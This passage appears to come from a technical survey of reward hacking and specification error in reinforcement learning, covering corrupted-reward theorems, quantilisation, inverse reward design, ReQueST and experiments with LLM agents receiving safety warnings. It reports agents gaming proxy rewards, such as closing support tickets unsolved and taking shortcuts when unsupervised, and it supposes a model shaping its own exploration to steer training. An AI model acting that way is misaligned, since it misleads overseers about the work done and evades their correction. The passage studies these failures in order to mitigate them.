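Wider sampling can reveal both a better solution and a flaw in the reward. Suppose a model finds a good new method once in 5,000 responses and an exploit once in 20,000, and the checker accepts both. With 256 responses per step, the good method takes about 20 steps to appear on average, and the exploit about 78. The good method has an 80% chance of appearing first. Taking four times as many samples would make both appear sooner without changing that probability.

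If the model made a single choice among complete responses, raising its sampling temperature from 1 to 2 would reduce the good method's lead over the exploit from 4:1 to 2:1, because a higher temperature evens out the probabilities. The chance of finding the good method first would fall to about 67%. If the temperature stayed at 1 but a better checker accepted the exploit only half the time, the good method would have an 89% chance of earning a reward first.

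A designer can estimate how often the model samples a known behaviour and how often the checker accepts it, but has to repeat the measurements as training changes the policy. A model that finds the good method first is protected from the exploit only while the good method gets more reward. If the checker accepts the exploit more often, the exploit can still take over once the model samples it. A model that understood its training might also shape its exploration to influence what training reinforces.

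## Exploration that gathers evidence about the true objective

An agent that trains on the proxy can try every behaviour and still learn nothing about the true reward. Suppose two candidate true rewards would produce the same observations, whatever the agent did. Every rule for exploring or assigning credit works from those observations, so it would produce the same behaviour under both. If the two rewards require different behaviour, the rule must fail under at least one of them. To do better, the agent needs a prior, which is an advance judgement about which true rewards are more likely, or another signal that would differ between the two cases.

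In an unsupervised episode of Absent Supervisor, the agent observes a reward of 47 for the shortcut and 41 for the detour. These may be the true rewards, or the shortcut may carry a hidden penalty of 30. Taking the detour loses 6 points in the first case, and taking the shortcut loses 24 in the second. As in the earlier bandit example, more episodes only confirm the observed rewards, so the agent needs a prior to choose. The detour is better on average if the probability of a hidden penalty is above 20%. The agent still needs a prior after supervised episodes, where it does observe the penalty, because they are equally consistent with a designer who always objects to the tile and one who objects only when the supervisor is present.

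### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turned this argument into a theorem. Their model has a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can vary by state, converts the true reward into the observed reward. They measure regret in true reward, relative to an agent that knows the world from the start. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

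The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. A state with true reward r in the first world has true reward 1 − r in the second, and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its two true returns over t steps add up to t. Let M and m be the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can get in the first world. The highest true return in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's two regrets therefore add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the first world, choosing the first world to make this regret as large as possible gives the theorem.

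Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even then, an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence and maximises expected true reward can have nearly the largest possible regret. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that looks best given its prior, and that state may be corrupt. No policy does better on average under the same prior, but this guarantee doesn't hold if the prior is wrong.

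### Decoupled feedback

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so it cannot check a corrupt state's inflated reward. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn about one state's reward while in another. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. If the robot can ask a person in the kitchen about showering, the fault in the shower doesn't affect the answer.

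"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state when it can observe each one either from a state known to be free of corruption or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the majority is right. For example, if two states may be corrupt, five reports are enough. The agent has to visit different states to collect these reports, so exploration reduces the specification error. A random walk collects them all in finite expected time.

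The theorem assumes that the error in a report depends on where the agent is when it receives the report. This assumption fits a faulty sensor but not the score in CoastRunners, which would overrate the lagoon by the same amount from anywhere on the course. All the reports would then agree on the same wrong value, so a majority vote would not correct it. Everitt and colleagues accept that biased human evaluators need a different analysis.

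### Quantilisation

Without a second signal, the agent can limit the damage by optimising less. The quantilising agent in Everitt and colleagues' analysis visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. It learns nothing further about the objective, but it will probably avoid the corrupt states if they are a small share of the list.

The guarantee requires that, for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Under this condition, if one of 1,000 states is corrupt, a threshold of 0.968 leaves at least 32 candidates. The agent picks the corrupt one with probability at most 1/32, so its average true reward is at least 0.968 × 31/32, or about 0.94. In general, if q of n states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/n), which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √(q/n))².

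In a test on a small grid, one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9 on both measures, and most other tiles had 0.1. These are the average true rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs:

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with softmax choices | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
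| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

An agent that chose evenly among the goals and the corrupt tile would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these averages, but with one goal the two higher thresholds did much worse than the theory predicts. The guarantee did not apply in any of these tests because too few tiles had high rewards.

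Softmax action selection, which favours higher-valued actions but doesn't always take the best one, helped little. Everitt and colleagues explain this with an example where one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one. Choosing randomly among actions nearly always leads to the corrupt state, whereas the quantiliser chooses between the two states, so it reaches the good one half the time.

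A quantiliser for a language model can sample from the highest-scoring responses of a reference policy. Sampling from the top tenth makes any response at most ten times as likely as before. If 1% of the reference's responses are exploits, at most 10% of the quantiliser's will be, however high they score. If 10% of the reference's responses are exploits, there is no protection, because exploits could fill the whole top tenth.

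### Treating the proxy as evidence

The designer's choice of proxy can itself be evidence about the true reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return from using the proxy in the training environment)

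A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule combines this model of the designer with a prior to give the probability of each possible true reward.

In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt, but forgets that the robot might meet lava. Suppose the true reward for lava could be −10, 0 or +10. The training environment contains no lava, so all three would have led to the same behaviour there, and the proxy reward's value of 0 for lava is not evidence for any of them. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava while it becomes fairly confident about grass and dirt.

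A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still drive through it. If the three values are equally likely, lava is worth 0 on average, and a robot that maximises average reward will not avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst case in a sample of plausible rewards. In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that treated the proxy as the true reward, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It would also avoid a pot of gold if it were uncertain of the gold's value, so they propose that the robot ask the designer follow-up questions.

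The method still needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also requires one, although it allows the true reward to come from a different set of functions than the proxy. Inverse reward design also assumes that the designers chose a proxy that works in training, and it corrects failures that appear somewhere new. But the CoastRunners exploit appeared in the game for which the designers had chosen the score. Assuming that they had foreseen the result of training would make the boat's circling count as evidence of what they wanted.

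### Asking people about behaviour

People can also judge behaviour directly. In online preference training, described earlier, people label the policy's new outputs in each round, and the reward model learns from those labels. Suppose the reward model gives honest work a score of 6 and three exploits scores of 9, 8 and 7, though each exploit is really worth 2. The policy first finds the exploit scored 9, and the new labels lower that score to 2. The next two rounds correct the other two exploits' scores in the same way, which leaves honest work with the highest score. With only the original labels, the policy would have stayed with the first exploit. More varied sampling could reveal several exploits in one round, provided that people recognise them.

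The labels cover only what the policy does. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, addressed this with a method called ReQueST, which asks about behaviour that has not happened:

1. The agent explores without a reward, and a model learns to predict the results of its actions.
2. An optimiser uses this model to construct hypothetical behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
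3. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions are good enough.
4. A planner chooses the agent's actions using the learned reward.

ReQueST constructs four kinds of query. The first maximises the predicted reward, which exposes behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. The second minimises the predicted reward, the third maximises disagreement among the networks, and the fourth maximises difference from behaviour already labelled. A setting controls how realistic the queries must be.

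In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left during training and in the upper right afterwards. Relabelling the policy's own behaviour produced no labels for the trap, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and the agent never entered one.

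Because Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that ordinary training would rarely reach the trap, the size of the gain is not typical. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game where training and testing had the same starting conditions, mainly because its queries were more varied. Realistic queries worked best in that game, whereas the navigation task needed unrealistic ones. The simulated users labelled everything with the true reward, but real people might misjudge strange hypothetical behaviour.

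The first step of ReQueST is a form of reward-free exploration. The data record how the world responds to actions, so they stay valid if the designer changes the reward. Reddy and colleagues note that the same model can serve any number of later tasks, which spreads the harm from any unsafe states the agent visited while exploring across those tasks.

Boat Race has eight cells and four moves, or 32 combinations, each with a fixed result. An agent that has tried all 32 can work out the best policy for any reward that depends on the cell and the move. The designer could plan with the proxy, see that it allows the boat to step back and forth, replace it with a reward for crossing a finishing line and plan again without collecting more data. An agent that had settled on the exploit would mostly have data about two cells. Reward-free data reduce the new data needed to act on a correction, although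 they do not reveal the true reward.

### One warning bit per step

Gallego tested how small the extra signal could be. A language model planned each episode using a short list of written rules. A monitor with access to the true reward sent one bit per step indicating whether that step was dangerous. After every three episodes, the model reviewed its plans, proxy returns and warnings, and rewrote the rules, but its parameters never changed. For comparison, Gallego ran the same loop without the warnings, and also ran the model with a fixed prompt and no reflection.

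The table gives median observed and true returns in the last of three rounds, with the range of true returns over three runs in brackets:

| World and model | With warnings | Proxy reward only | Fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 / 43 (35 to 43) | 45 / 35 (35 to 38) | 44 / 38 (35 to 38) |
| Box-pushing, Gemini 3 Flash | 43 / 43 (all 43) | 45 / 35 (all 35) | 45 / 35 (all 35) |
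| Off-switch, Claude | 42 / 42 (all 42) | 38 / 38 (all 38) | 38 / 38 (all 38) |
| Off-switch, Gemini | 14 / 14 (0 to 42) | 14 / 14 (0 to 28) | 14 / 14 (0 to 27) |
| Absent Supervisor, Claude | 27 / 25 (17 to 41) | 37 / 17 (all 17) | 37 / 17 (all 17) |
| Absent Supervisor, Gemini | 41 / 41 (all 41) | 41 / 41 (17 to 41) | 27 / 17 (all 17) |
| Boat Race, Claude | 10 / 20 (all 20) | −5 / −10 (−11 to 20) | 10 / 20 (all 20) |
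| Boat Race, Gemini | 10 / 20 (2.7 to 20) | 4 / 12 (−16 to 20) | 10 / 20 (all 20) |
| Whisky and gold, Claude | 44 / 44 (all 44) | 44 / 44 (all 44) | 1 / −4 (all −4) |
| Whisky and gold, Gemini | 44 / 44 (all 44) | 44 / 44 (43 to 44) | 1 / −4 (all −4) |

Gallego reports that safe behaviour emerged within one or two rounds (5 to 15 episodes) in both these worlds and a set of text-based tasks. The rules were often accurate. For example, in the box-pushing world, Claude wrote that entering the box's cell was dangerous from the north and safe from the west. A single bit per episode was also enough in the three worlds where Gallego tabulates the results, though learning sometimes took a round longer.

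With warnings, the median true return was higher than with either alternative in four of the ten rows and tied with the better one in the other six. In Boat Race, the fixed prompt already led to perfect laps. In the whisky world, both models learned to avoid the drink from the proxy return alone.

The warnings have a gap, which shows in Claude's median of 25 in Absent Supervisor. The monitor warns the agent only when a step's true reward is below its observed reward, so it doesn't warn the agent for crossing the punishment tile under supervision. The published figures are consistent with three runs: one that always took the detour (41 / 41), one that crossed the tile in two supervised episodes without a warning (25 / 25), and one that crossed it in all three episodes, one of them unsupervised (27 / 17). Gallego reports 41 for both models in the text, but only Claude's best run reached that.

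Gemini's average score of 14 in the off-switch world probably reflects bad luck. One uninterrupted episode scored 42 and the other two scored 0, and Gemini never pressed the button in the final round of those runs.

Reflecting on the proxy alone made performance on Boat Race worse. In one run with Claude, the true return fell from 20 to 0 to −10 over three rounds. The proxy return also fell, from 10 to 0 to −5, so this was not reward hacking. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked the model to work out which actions were dangerous but reported "No safety warnings" after every episode, including the dangerous ones. The experiment therefore compares true warnings with false reassurance.

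A text-based task shows reward hacking more clearly. An agent handles ten support tickets. Closing a ticket without solving it earns 3 proxy points but has a true value of −1, while solving it earns 1 point on both measures. Without warnings, Gemini closed all ten without solving them, for a proxy return of 30 and a true return of −10. With warnings, it solved them all. The fixed prompt led to the same exploit, so reflection did not cause it. Claude's median true return even rose from −10 to −1 when it reflected on the proxy alone.

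### False warnings

Gallego also tested Claude with false warnings added at random to between 5% and 50% of safe steps. At 50%, the true return averaged 85% of its level without noise, but the effect varied widely between worlds. The return fell from 43 to 35 in the box-pushing world and from 41 to 17 in Absent Supervisor, and 35 and 17 are the returns from using the exploit every time. The warnings still helped only in the off-switch world, since Claude did well in the remaining two worlds without them. In Boat Race, the return fell to −10 at 5% noise and then recovered at higher rates. The noise-free return of 41 in Absent Supervisor matches only Claude's best run in the main experiment, so these figures may come from single runs.

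More exploration can separate true warnings from false ones, because a dangerous step produces a warning on every visit. If each visit to a safe step has an independent 50% chance of producing one, five warnings in five visits are 32 times as likely for a dangerous step as for a safe one. The model has few chances to repeat a step five times in nine episodes.

Counting the warnings in each episode can be misleading, because a longer route collects more false ones. If the false-warning rate is p, the unsupervised shortcut produces 1 + 2p warnings on average and the safe detour produces 9p. Above about 14%, the detour produces more warnings than the shortcut. This may help explain why Claude's performance in Absent Supervisor collapsed at 20%. It cannot explain the box-pushing result, where performance fell at 10% even though the safe route produces fewer warnings until the rate reaches 33%.

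Gallego did not test missed warnings but suspects they would do more harm than false ones. Repeated visits can expose a false warning, but a monitor that always misses a particular hazard gives the agent no evidence of it.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as a sign that a reward may be wrong. With the paper's settings, the agent scores each action as

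score = estimated value / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

where σₘ is the disagreement among five value estimates and σₕ is the disagreement among three simulated annotators. In a gridworld, the agent could collect 4 proxy points from a trap or 10 points for reaching the goal. An ordinary Q-learner visited the trap about 16 times per episode. With the full method, visits fell to about zero. Value disagreement alone reduced them to 4, and annotator disagreement alone to 9.

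The annotator disagreement was built into the experiment. Two annotators added small random errors to the true reward everywhere. The third added errors with a standard deviation of 1.0 in traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so Singha had in effect marked the traps by hand. Averaging the three labels would also have been more useful than measuring their spread, since by the paper's formulas the average label for a trap would typically be within about 0.35 of the true reward.

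Nobody set the value disagreement by hand, but it measures uncertainty about the proxy return, and Singha reports that it tends to shrink with experience. With enough experience, it would therefore fail to steer the agent away from the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, as pessimism failed to do in the bandit example. Real annotators could also share a mistake, as groups of reward models sometimes do.

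When values are negative, the formula also rewards disagreement instead of penalizing it. An action worth −12 with a total disagreement of 1 scores −6, so the agent would prefer it to an action that is certainly worth −10.

The reported returns are also hard to reconcile. The full method's observed return of 9.1 matches a direct ten-step walk to the goal, but its true return of −4.0 matches 40 steps without reaching the goal. The paper reports the gap as 3.2, but it should be 13.1.

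### Could the designer simply write a better reward?

Anyone who can supply such a signal could add it to the reward as a penalty. If the penalty were large enough, ordinary exploration and credit assignment could then find the intended behaviour. In three of Gallego's gridworlds, subtracting 7 points for each true warning would be enough. The detour would score 41 against 40 for the unsupervised shortcut, the sideways push would score 43 against 38 for the corner, and in Boat Race any penalty for moving anticlockwise would break the tie. The off-switch world would need a penalty of more than 17 points, because the button route earns 38 while the direct route averages 21, with interrupted episodes earning 0 in Gallego's version.

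Gallego replies that recognising a dangerous step is easier than writing a rule that covers every dangerous step in advance. A reviewer may see that a box is stuck in a corner without having thought to mention corners beforehand. This is a good reason to collect judgements during training, but Gallego's experiments do not test it, because the monitor computed its warnings from the true reward. Reddy and colleagues' simulated users also relied on the true reward. Everitt and colleagues concede the objection when the designer knows exactly how the observed and true rewards are related, since the designer could then define an uncorrupted reward.

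The objection is weaker when human judgements are hard to obtain and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Reddy and colleagues' simulated users could have labelled the trap correctly at any time, but they were never asked about it when they labelled only the policy's own behaviour. In such cases, the judgements correct the reward, and exploration determines which errors people get the chance to correct.
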